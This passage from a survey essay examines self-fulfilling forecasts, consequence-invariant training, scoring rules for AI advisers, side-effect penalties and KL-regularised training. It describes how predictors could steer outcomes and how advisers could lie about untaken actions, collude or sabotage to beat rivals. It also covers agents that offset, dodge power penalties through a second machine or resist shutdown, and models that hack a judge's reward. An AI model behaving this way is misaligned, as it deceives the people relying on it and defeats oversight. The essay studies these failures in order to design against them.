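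The range also leaves out the good outcome. Heitzig defends excluding 80% and 90% by arguing that someone who starts from the baseline and keeps asking will never reach them. But the founder and the investors might be able to agree to act on 90% if they knew that such confidence would sustain itself. To allow for this, Heitzig offers an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every honest single forecast. In the simulation this set runs from 10% to 90%, so the founder learns very little from it, and announcing it leads to a 41% chance of success. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so the designer still has to choose between them, though only once and before anyone asks a question.

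The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Under the conditions of the interval theorem, a baseline of 79% gives a range of 10% to 79%, and a baseline of 81% gives 81% to 90%. Retraining had the same jump at 80%, but there it depended on the starting forecast, which was a setting in an algorithm. The baseline is at least a fact about the founder's situation, though it depends on how people interpret a refusal to answer. If the oracle answers every other founder, investors may take its silence as bad news.

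Scoring a set is also difficult, and Heitzig cites earlier work on why proper scoring rules don't extend easily to sets. Heitzig's solution is to train a network to predict a single probability for each range the oracle might announce, and to use a fixed search procedure to find the smallest self-consistent range. If the oracle publishes "10% to 40%" and the network predicted 22% for that range, an ordinary logarithmic score can compare the 22% with what happens. Training must never adjust the network according to which range the search selected.

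However, the search also relies on the network's estimates for ranges that nobody announced, and no outcome can correct those estimates. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. It matters most when the baseline is near a threshold, where a small error in the estimate for one unannounced range could change the answer from "81% to 90%" into something close to "10% to 81%".

For forecasts of several numbers at once, Heitzig replaces intervals with many-sided shapes from a finite list, so that the search always ends. This guarantee is weak in practice because the upper limit for two numbers at a precision of one percentage point is about two trillion steps, and each step also requires considering the narrower answers that readers might adopt.

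### A written rule for the choice

Bengio and colleagues use separate code, which they call the scaffold, to decide what to publish. Their predictor only estimates what would follow from each possible forecast q, so it never has to choose among fixed points.

The predictor must treat a published forecast as an intervention, which can change beliefs about the future but not about the past. If a system treated its own forecast of 90% as evidence, it might conclude that the company had been sound all along. As an intervention, the forecast can still lead investors to send money, but it is not evidence that the company was already sound.

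The scaffold then looks for forecasts that satisfy

q = Q(success | the system publishes q),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. If there are several, it must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues would allow it to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If no forecast satisfies the equation, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. For the health agency this is 50%, which prevents the outbreak and misses the true probability by 50 points.

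Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule of picking the forecast that commits least about the future, regardless of the consequences. If that means the forecast closest to even odds, the founder's AI would announce 80%, the only unstable forecast of the three.

The table applies these rules to the founder, using Heitzig's formulas.

| Rule | Published answer | Chance of success that follows |
|---|---|---|
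| Best quadratic score among honest forecasts | 10% or 90% (tied) | 10% or 90% |
| Retraining from 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Closest to even odds | 80% | 80% |
| Least harm, if failure is the harm | 90% | 90% |
| Smallest self-consistent interval | 10% to 40% | 22% |
| Even-handed set | 10% to 90% | 41% |

All these answers are self-consistent, and the chance of success ranges from 10% to 90%. A rule that ignores consequences still affects the outcome, and a designer who adopts one has decided not to consider those effects. The harm rule also steers the outcome, but it takes consequences into account explicitly, so people can read it and object. Investors who lose money on a company with a 90% chance of success may well do so, because they might have preferred a different definition of harm. An audit can confirm that the scaffold followed its rule, but not that the predictor's estimates of harm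 were right.

Heitzig proposes the smallest self-consistent set as a criterion for the scaffold because this criterion includes no adjustable preference between outcomes. The two designs are not yet compatible, since the scaffold publishes one forecast and Heitzig's rule produces a set.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

A written rule helps only if the predictor's estimates don't already favour some outcome. The proposed safeguard is consequence-invariant training, which Fornasiere and colleagues describe as removing every training signal about a prediction's effects, so that no preference about those effects could alter an update. The predictor may learn to forecast consequences, but training must not reward or select it for what happens when people see its answers. This means developers also can't choose between saved versions by their accuracy after deployment.

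Bengio and colleagues turn this into a mathematical condition. Let σ be a shuffle of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle and every question about y given x,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Training is consequence-invariant if shuffling a predictor before an update has the same effect as shuffling it afterwards.

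Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. If the published probability of a step to the right is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong. Swapping left and right is a permitted shuffle, so an invariant predictor that forecasts 75% at position +3 must forecast 25% at −3. To draw the marker towards +5 from both positions, it would have to forecast more than 50% at each, which invariance rules out.

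The condition doesn't rule out steering the marker to 0, because that target is its own mirror image. More generally, it protects only against preferences between futures that some shuffle can exchange. A founder's success and failure may not be exchangeable, since they may look very different in past data about companies.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal target of training, the Bayesian posterior, is consequence-invariant. The posterior follows from the prior and the data by the rules of probability, and a shuffle changes neither the prior nor the data. Bengio and colleagues have not proved that removing every explicit signal about consequences makes a real training process meet this condition, and they acknowledge that outsiders would find this hard to test.

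### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Training stops before a predictor matches its ideal target, and the imperfect predictor could be dangerous by accident. To bound the probability of this, Bengio and colleagues fix a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, behind a guardrail that withholds risky answers, raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of H. If H has a 1% chance when the system never answers, a limit of 0.1 allows a chance of about 1.1%.

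The paper's bound on the probability of training a dangerous predictor is C_bad × R_shell. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any narrow band of training loss, measured before training, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply the share in any band. A trained predictor's chance of being dangerous, given the band it ends up in, is therefore at most C_bad times that band's original share, which is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed this bound either.

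The inequality is proved, but it is informative only if both factors are small. If training could turn a one-in-a-billion share into a certainty, C_bad would be a billion and the bound would be 100%. Consequence-invariance is the main argument for a small C_bad, but training could still favour dangerous predictors by coincidence if it rewards some feature that tends to accompany danger.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

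Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. Its main weakness is the assumption that errors are independent, since a network uses the same parameters for every message. If 1% of predictors had learned that a warm tone means a message is safe, that one mistake could lead all of them to make all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their more detailed bound weakens if harmful errors lie in directions where a predictor can vary widely at about the same loss.

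The assumption must also hold at every level of loss. R_shell includes the low-loss bands, where predictors are good enough to model people, plans and deception. Harmful plans are less plausible in networks that predict badly, as nearly all random networks do. Random sampling would almost never produce a network in the low-loss bands, so nobody can directly measure the share of dangerous networks there. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching trained networks for dangerous ones, which could refute a claimed value of R_shell but not confirm it. People who expect capable predictors to acquire goals would dispute the assumption that few such networks are dangerous, so the theorem is no reason for them to change their minds.

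Even with a perfect predictor, small risks can add up because the guardrail checks answers one at a time. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of H by 0.01 and the effects added, a 1% chance of H would become 99.6%. Bengio and colleagues therefore also assume that the whole sequence of answers stays within the limit. They leave out misuse, honest mistakes due to missing data, and interactions between several predictors.

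### When outcomes become the next training data

The ban on learning from consequences applies only within each training run. Bengio and colleagues let developers add observed consequences to the data for a later run, which partly restores the feedback from the system's answers to its training.

Suppose the system publishes a forecast of 10% for each of 1,000 similar founders, and about 900 of them fail. If the new records include the published forecasts as interventions, the next predictor learns that announcing 10% leads to a 10% success rate, but learns nothing about announcing 90%. If the records contain only the companies and their results, this is ordinary retraining that starts from the first system's choice, and the next predictor learns that such companies usually fail and forecasts accordingly.

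A predictor is not rewarded for the failures under either kind of record. But the safety bound covers only one run that starts from random parameters. If each of 50 such runs had a risk of at most one in a million, the total risk would be at most 50 in a million. A run that continued from the previous predictor's parameters would start with whatever share of dangerous predictors the earlier run had produced, so the original R_shell would no longer apply.

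Selection between runs could bring the reward back. Suppose a company maintains two designs and keeps whichever better predicts the data collected since its last release. A design whose forecasts had made its customers more predictable would have an advantage, even though no single run included a reward for doing so. Under similar selection, Krueger and colleagues' learners began to change their own circumstances. The ban on choosing saved versions by their post-deployment accuracy applies only within a run. To extend it to selection between runs, developers would have to compare designs only on data that earlier forecasts had not influenced, and such data become scarcer as more people act on the forecasts.

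## Can advice about actions be scored without rewarding steering?

A published forecast usually changes an event by changing what people decide to do. A decision-maker can therefore ask what would happen under each available action, instead of asking for a single forecast. Once the action is fixed, the forecast can no longer affect the outcome, so each question has one right answer.

Hudson gives the example of an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. As with the health agency's outbreak threshold, retraining never settles on a forecast for these patients. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the extra care, so 90% of them die. If doctors ask for the risk with and without the extra care and get honest answers,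 they will provide it.

But then nobody finds out whether the untreated risk was really 90%. A decision-maker can check only the forecast for the action they took, so the adviser has a new way to steer the decision.

### A lie that nobody can check

Suppose action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B succeeds 10% of the time. The decision-maker, or "principal", takes whichever action the adviser forecasts is more likely to succeed. The adviser then earns the quadratic score, a proper scoring rule, on its forecast for that action.

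| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | True chance of success | Adviser's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | A | 60% | 0.52 |
| 5% | 10% | B | 10% | 0.82 |

The adviser gains 0.30 by understating A's chance of success, because B's failure is easier to predict than A's success. The adviser's record stays perfect, since the forecast for B was honest and nobody tries A to test the other forecast. In intensive care, an honest forecast scores 0.82 for a patient who doesn't get extra care and 0.68 for one who does. The adviser therefore does best by claiming that the extra care would raise the risk of death above 90%.

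Othman and Sandholm proved in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that no symmetric scoring rule can avoid rewarding steering if the principal always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to say which outcomes are good.

When the only outcomes are success and failure, the adviser can get either action chosen by lying about the other, and will pick the one with the higher honest score. That choice suits the principal only if the honest score always rises with the chance of success. But a symmetric rule gives a 10% chance of success the same honest score as a 90% chance.

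Competition between forecasters doesn't necessarily help. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which run a separate prediction market for each action and cancel the bets on actions nobody takes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 67% chance of profit and wind 40%. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 33%.

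Only this trader knows that solar is the worse choice. If the trader just corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because it has not improved the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company believes the claim and chooses solar, and the trader earns 2/9 of a point for the solar correction.

### Taking every action sometimes

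Chen and colleagues show that an adviser has a strict incentive to give an honest forecast for every action if the principal chooses at random, gives each action some chance, and divides the score by the probability of the action taken. If an action has a 1% chance, the score for its forecast is multiplied by 100 when the principal takes it, so every forecast counts equally on average.

Suppose the principal takes the action that looks better 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. An honest adviser's expected score is 0.52 + 0.82 = 1.34. Forecasting 5% for A still makes the principal take B nearly every time, but it lowers the adviser's expected score to 0.735.

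Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question only if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to the ones less likely to be graded. They also prove that a decision market needs this randomness. Two traders who disagree only about an action the principal will never take expect the same score from any given forecast, so no scoring rule can make both of them strictly prefer honesty. The requirement is slightly weaker with a single adviser, but the principal must still give every action some chance of being chosen after almost any forecast.

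In the example, the randomness lowers the principal's success rate by only half a percentage point. But if one action would probably kill a patient, a doctor who randomly draws it should refuse to carry it out. An adviser who expects that refusal can lie freely about the action. Making the bad action rarer doesn't solve this, and Hudson points out that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. If the principal takes an action once in a million decisions, the adviser's forecast for it is tested only about that often.

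Bad actions do no real-world harm in a simulation. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulates agents that learn from strictly proper decision scores. Their task is a contextual bandit, in which a system sees some background information, picks an action and learns only that action's result.

### Paying the adviser in shares

Another remedy is to give the adviser a stake in the principal's success. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that if the principal always follows the adviser's recommendation, every rule that rewards honesty amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the result.

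Suppose the adviser can buy shares that each pay 1 if the recommended action succeeds and 0 if it fails. The price rises as the adviser buys more, so that m shares cost m²/2 in total. An adviser who recommends A buys until the next share costs 0.6, the share's expected value. The purchase reveals A's chance of success and earns the adviser an expected profit of 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18. Recommending B would earn only 0.005. The adviser now prefers the better action, and the principal never has to take the worse one.

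Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule of this kind can't strictly reward honesty about anything beyond the recommendation and its expected utility. Suppose a hospital values full recovery at 1, partial recovery at 0.5 and death at 0. A certain partial recovery and an even chance of full recovery or death are both worth 0.5, so the adviser has no reason to report which of the two a treatment offers. Rewarding that detail would again give the adviser a reason to favor predictable treatments.

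The principal also has to measure utility, which the symmetric rules didn't require. Hudson objects that people often can't specify what they value in enough detail. The chosen action might also change what the principal wants, or their ability to report it. An adviser paid according to patients' satisfaction would benefit from a drug that made patients satisfied with anything.

### Paying advisers for the difference

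Hudson's solution keeps the symmetric score but uses two or more advisers. Each adviser's pay is their own score on the action taken, minus the average score of the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, o) − average of s(pⱼ, o) over the other advisers j,

where s is a symmetric, strictly proper score, pᵢ is adviser i's forecast for that action and o is the outcome. If B is easier to predict than A, choosing B raises both terms equally and the gain cancels. The same cancellation removes any reward for making the world less predictable. An adviser can't control the subtracted term except by influencing which action the principal takes, so for any given action the best forecast is still the honest one.

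How the principal chooses also matters. In Hudson's main theorem, the principal judges each action by the most favourable forecast any adviser gives it, then takes the action that looks best. If all the advisers know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium (a set of forecasts where no adviser can do better by changing only their own), the principal takes the best action and every adviser forecasts that action honestly.

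With two advisers and the same actions A and B, the possible lies work out as follows.

| Forecasts | Action taken | Adviser 1's expected score | Adviser 1's score after switching to honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| Only adviser 1 says 5% for A | A | −0.605 | 0 |
| Both say 5% for A | B | 0 | 0.605 |
| Only adviser 1 says 70% for B | B | −0.72 | 0 |
| Both say 70% for B | B | 0 | 0.72 |

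The principal uses the higher of the two advisers' forecasts for each action, so one adviser who understates A's chances alone doesn't change the decision. If both understate them, either can get A chosen by telling the truth and then beat the other's bad forecast. If both overstate B's chances, either can tell the truth about B without changing the decision. A principal who used the lower forecast would lose this protection. If both advisers said 5% for A, neither could get it chosen by being honest, so the false forecasts would persist.

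Hudson also proves that this form of reward is essentially the only one that works. To lead the principal to the best action whatever the principal's preferences, a symmetric rule must give each adviser their own proper score minus the average of the others' scores. It can add only an amount that depends solely on the other advisers' forecasts. Hudson concludes that developers shouldn't expect this incentive for honesty to arise by accident. The theorem covers only symmetric rules, so it doesn't exclude shares, which treat success and failure differently.

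### Disagreements and untaken actions

A principal who hears forecasts of 60% and 5% from two advisers may not want to ignore the lower one. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts also works with two advisers, if the principal's preferences meet a standard condition that expected-utility maximisers satisfy.

With three advisers, averaging can fail. Suppose A succeeds 60% of the time and B 55%, but all three advisers say 0% for A. One adviser alone can raise A's average to at most about 33% and lower B's to about 37%, so the principal still chooses B. Two advisers together could expose the lie and gain from doing so. Hudson therefore recovers the result for larger groups by letting advisers form coalitions, or by having the principal occasionally leave one adviser, chosen at random, out of the average.

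None of these rules strictly rewards honesty about actions the principal doesn't take, but competition between advisers limits how much they can lie. Suppose a third action, C, succeeds 55% of the time, and one adviser forecasts 45%. A rival could forecast just over 60%, get C chosen and win, because that forecast is off by about 5 points while the first adviser's is off by 10. This limits lies about actions that are nearly the best, but does little to prevent lies about clearly bad ones like B.

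The principal can get honest forecasts for more actions by randomising among those that seem acceptable. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires the principal to risk taking a disastrous action. Hudson also describes a rule under which the principal takes an action the advisers disagree about whenever there is one. This makes honesty strictly best for every action, but small errors in the forecasts would make the choice almost arbitrary, so the rule is too fragile to use.

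Vague descriptions of actions allow steering. A diner who asks only which restaurant to visit might order a cheap dish because the adviser predicted a disappointing meal. Describing the options in more detail prevents this but requires many more forecasts. Hudson proposes splitting the options into two groups, asking what would follow from continuing with each, discarding one group and repeating. This takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options, and Hudson proves that it preserves the incentive for honesty.

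### Training a model against its own copy

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The simulated principal chose actions randomly but was more likely to choose those with higher expected utility. Hudson deliberately included the effect of each forecast on the principal's choice in training, so the models had a direct incentive to steer.

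Without any countermeasure, models became most accurate about the actions the principal took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, while the principal's utility stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself because the worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by keeping the principal from taking that action, which left it less chance to correct the forecast.

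Hudson compared these models with two versions of joint scoring. One scored the model against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model. Under both versions, accuracy improved across all the actions, and the principal's utility kept rising.

Hudson next took models that had already learned to steer and trained them further, either with one of the two versions of joint scoring or with the effect of the forecast on the principal's choice removed from the training signal. All three methods reduced the manipulation. Joint scoring with the frozen copy gave about the same results as removing the effect directly, because the steering part of the gradient is the change in the action probabilities multiplied by the difference between the two scores. That difference is zero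 when the forecasts are identical, which leaves only the fitting term.

The dropout version removed manipulation faster and more completely, and gave the principal higher utility. Its advantage over removing the effect directly was statistically significant, but its advantage over the frozen copy was not. Hudson suggests that small differences between the forecasts help because the more accurate forecaster then gains from having an action tried. The results were similar with squared error instead of the logarithmic score, with averaged forecasts, and with models first trained on historical data.

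Gradient training on fixed records already leaves out the steering term, so it doesn't need joint scoring. Joint scoring matters more when a developer selects models by their results after deployment, or when a system searches for the answer with the highest expected score. The simulation tested neither case.

### Collusion and unequal knowledge

Under joint scoring, the advisers' scores add up to zero whichever action the principal takes, so as a group they neither gain nor lose by steering. If both had a small outside reason to prefer B, they could agree to say 5% for A without penalty. The only deterrent is the 0.605 that either could gain by breaking the agreement. This might not deter two copies of one model, because each could expect the other to break the agreement whenever it did. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a paper on paying for natural-language advice, lists collusion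 and correlation between advisers among the unsolved problems.

Using advisers with different training would make collusion harder, but Hudson's theorem assumes that all of them know the true probabilities. Suppose A succeeds 60% of the time and B 40%, but one adviser wrongly believes that B succeeds only 10% of the time. The better-informed adviser can get B chosen by forecasting just over 60% for it. That forecast is off by about 20 percentage points and the rival's by 30, so the better-informed adviser earns about 0.1 by lying, compared with zero for an honest forecast.

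Unequal knowledge can mislead the principal even when everyone is honest. In the solar and wind example, suppose one adviser believes the market's 67% forecast for solar, while the other knows the true figure is 33%. A principal who uses the most favourable forecasts will choose solar. When many actions are uncertain, this principal will tend to choose the one that somebody has overestimated most.

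Hudson considers unequal information less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model. The dropout models didn't become dishonest despite their small disagreements. But this solution relies on nearly identical advisers, which are also the most likely to coordinate.

### Advisers who can change the outcome

Hudson's proof assumes that advisers influence the world only through the principal's choice. An adviser who could also interfere with the chosen action would have a reason to do so, to prove a rival adviser wrong.

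Suppose both advisers would honestly forecast a 60% chance that A succeeds, and one of them can secretly decide whether it does. This adviser can score 1 either by forecasting 100% and making A succeed or by forecasting 0% and sabotaging it. The rival scores 0.68 if A succeeds and 0.28 if it fails. The principal takes A in both cases because of the rival's forecast. Under joint scoring, the adviser's reward is its score minus the rival's, which is 0.32 for helping and 0.72 for sabotage. The ordinary quadratic score would give the same reward for both. Joint scoring removes the reward for making the world predictable to everyone, but adds one for surprising the other adviser.

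Shares give the opposite incentive, since their owner profits from success. For the same reason, Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a principal with several advisers must not let any of them bet against the project. Chen and colleagues cite Shi and others, who in 2009 designed scores for forecasters who can act, so that forecasters benefit only from helpful actions. Like shares, these scores depend on what the principal wants.

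An adviser might also influence the record of the outcome instead of the outcome. This is a particular risk when a language model reads the advice and later judges whether it was good. Della Penna proposes letting the advice shape the decision, but not letting each adviser's report influence the judgement that determines their pay.

Della Penna also calculates how much influence a payment scheme can tolerate. Let γ be the least that honesty earns over any lie when the judgement is independent, and let D be the most the adviser could gain from the decision itself. Let L be the most that pay can vary with the judgement, and ε the most that the adviser's report can shift its probabilities. Honesty remains the best policy if

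γ > D + 2Lε.

If pay can vary by $100 and the report can shift the probabilities by five percentage points, influence over the judge can reduce the extra pay for honesty by at most $10. An adviser with $20 at stake in the decision will then be honest if honesty would otherwise earn more than $30 extra. Raising all payments tenfold makes the $20 stake relatively unimportant, but it also raises the $10 to $100, so higher pay can't make up for a judge that the adviser can influence too easily.

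## What happens when a penalty's baseline moves with the agent?

An agent that moves objects, spends money or edits files can do harm in more ways than its designers can list in its reward. Side-effect penalties therefore lower the agent's reward for any departure from a baseline. If the agent's own behaviour helps set that baseline, the agent may be able to reduce the penalty by changing the baseline.

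For robots and other agents that act in an environment, the baseline is usually a state of the world, while for language models it is another policy, normally the model before reinforcement learning.

### Sushi, vases and three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(s_t, a_t) − β d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where r is the task reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, s_{t+1} is the state that follows, and s′_{t+1} is the baseline state. The function d measures how far apart those two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. With a suitable β, a robot crossing a room walks around a vase, because the detour costs less than the penalty for breaking it. A robot making an omelette still breaks eggs, because the omelette is worth more than the penalty.

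Their measure of distance, relative reachability, counts lost options:

d(s_t; s′_t) = average over all states x of max(R(s′_t; x) − R(s_t; x), 0).

R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, gets smaller as x takes more steps to reach, and is 0 if the agent can no longer get there. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach, so the penalty grows with the damage.

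The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, which works well if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state is out of reach and the agent receives a penalty. The agent therefore takes the dish off the belt, which is an example of interference, where an agent prevents a change that it didn't cause.

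The inaction baseline removes that incentive by comparing the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for it. Now suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. If the rescue earns 1 point and each step with a whole vase carries a penalty of 0.1, an agent that leaves the vase safe for 30 steps scores −2. An agent that collects the reward and puts the vase straight back on the belt keeps most of its point. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. In their experiments, it occurred whenever the distance measure penalized the rescue.

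A third baseline, adapted from work by Turner and others, is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. This stepwise baseline follows the agent's own policy up to the previous step. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward. From then on the safe vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back on the belt would not reduce the penalty. The sushi's movement isn't penalized either, because the belt would have moved whatever the agent did on that step. In this case a baseline that moves with the agent gives better behaviour than one that doesn't.

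### Looking ahead from a moving baseline

A penalty with a stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. Immediately after the action the vase is still whole, so comparing that state with the baseline shows no breakage. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the agent's earlier decision to put it there, so the vase is broken in the baseline too and the agent is never penalized.

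Krakovna and colleagues fix this with inaction rollouts, which are simulations of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. One simulation starts from the actual state and the other from the baseline state. The vase on the belt breaks in only one of them, so the agent pays when it puts the vase there. Turner's group compared the two futures at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, using the weighted average

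RV(s_t) = (1 − γ)[V(s_t) + γV(s_{t+1}) + γ²V(s_{t+2}) + …],

where V measures what the agent could still achieve from each simulated state and γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, a vase that breaks two steps after the action costs 0.9², or 81%, of what it would cost if it broke at once.

In Krakovna and colleagues' small grid worlds, this combination avoided both interference and offsetting. It did so with both relative reachability and attainable utility, a measure of how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn a range of other rewards. They describe avoiding these behaviours as a bare minimum for safety, not a full solution. Their worlds had a clearly defined "do nothing" action and dynamics simple enough to simulate. In a more complex setting, the penalty for a delayed effect would be only as accurate as the agent's predictions.

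### When doing nothing is dangerous

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue that inaction is often a poor baseline, using the example of a car on a motorway, where doing nothing is unsafe. The stepwise baseline compares each steering action with letting go of the wheel, which soon leads to a crash in the simulated futures. If the measure counts only lost options, any harm that the simulated crash would also have caused, such as a dented door, adds nothing to the penalty. The agent is penalized once for the action that made inaction dangerous, such as joining the motorway, and its later actions are compared with a crash. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was already moving.

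Lindner and colleagues also argue that offsetting is sometimes what people want. A robot on its way to the shops opens the front door, and the wind could blow in and knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the robot is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the simulated future where the robot does nothing more. Closing the door would save the vase but would not cancel that penalty.

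Whether undoing an effect is good depends on the purpose of the task. Opening the door is a means to the shopping, so closing it afterwards is good. Keeping the vase safe is the purpose of taking it off the belt, so putting it back is bad. A baseline contains no information about which changes are means and which are ends. In 2020, Krakovna and others proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it accept serious side effects. Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off.

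Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at a time and compares each plan with doing nothing for the same period. Closing the door then reduces the penalty if the agent opened it in the same period, while older changes become part of the baseline. A period of one step gives the stepwise baseline, and a period as long as the agent's life gives the inaction baseline. Naiff and Goel think that undoing old changes is the more dangerous kind of offsetting, because people will have made decisions that depend on those changes. For example, if a town has grown up around a bridge the agent built, the residents would not want the agent to remove it. The compromise still misses harm that arrives after the period ends, and the agent can still undo useful work within the period.

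Better prediction can make the problem worse. In a chaotic environment, even walking across a room eventually changes the weather, so an agent with a very accurate model predicts that every action leads to a world unlike the baseline. Lindner and colleagues conclude that such an agent will either do nothing or, if the designer lowers β until it acts, receive too small a penalty for real harm. Naiff and Goel point out another problem that no choice of baseline fixes. Measures such as attainable utility depend on what the agent itself can achieve, so an agent penalized for gaining power could avoid the penalty by building a second machine that gains the power instead, as long as the agent doesn't control that machine.

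The stepwise baseline remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for the reason Krakovna and colleagues gave, that it penalizes each effect only once. Other recent proposals specify the default more carefully. For AI agents with access to ledgers, databases and production systems, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) writes the default action into a contract, so the operator can't see the charge first and then pick the default that makes it lowest. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces inaction with a reference action, which designers can name in advance or take from a baseline policy. A hospital could then compare surgery with a less invasive treatment instead of with no treatment.

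Another possible default is handing over control. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's proposal to measure an agent against one that always delegates to a human. Kosoy uses this baseline to judge performance, but a side-effect penalty could use it too. The car on the motorway would then default to returning the wheel to the driver instead of letting go of it, which is safer only if the driver is ready.

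The penalty's weight matters as much as the default. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility but adjusts the weight while the agent runs, which formally bounds how often the agent exceeds the permitted limit. That bound covers whatever the designers chose to measure, so it doesn't resolve the question about the door.

### Staying close to a reference policy

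Developers of language models face a similar problem, because the reward they train on only approximates what they want. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve school mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. The model answered 37.5% of the test problems correctly before training and 1.9% after training with no penalty. The researchers saw models in this setting fill their answers with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, which led the judge to give undeservedly high scores.

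The usual protection is a penalty for departing from a reference policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective:

Choose π to maximise J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with the response y drawn from π.

R(y) is the reward for response y, and π_ref is often the model just before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses that π gives. It is zero if the policies are identical and large if π often gives responses that π_ref almost never gives. With this penalty, Ackermann and colleagues' model reached 55.5% on the same problems with the same judge.

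The best policy for this objective has a simple form. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β ln Z is the same for every π, and the KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. Ideal training therefore multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(R(y)/β) and rescales the result. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities increases by a factor of e^(1/β). This factor is close to 1 when β is large and grows as β shrinks, until the reward dominates.

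### Ten rounds of a moving reference

In long training runs, the penalty can almost stop the policy from learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL penalty came to dominate the loss as training went on, so each update changed the policy less. The paper addresses this with reference resets, which periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy. The penalty then falls to zero and training can continue.

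Ackermann and colleagues work out what this does to the ideal policy. The first round multiplies the original probabilities by exp(R/β). The second round starts from that result and multiplies by exp(R/β) again. After k rounds,

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(kR(y)/β) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/(β/k)).

When the baseline resets each round, k rounds with penalty weight β have the same ideal solution as a single round with weight β/k. For example, ten rounds allow as much drift as one round with a tenth of the penalty weight.

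Suppose β is 1, and 1% of a model's responses exploit a flaw in the reward and score 1 point higher than all the others. Each round multiplies the odds of an exploit by e, or about 2.7.

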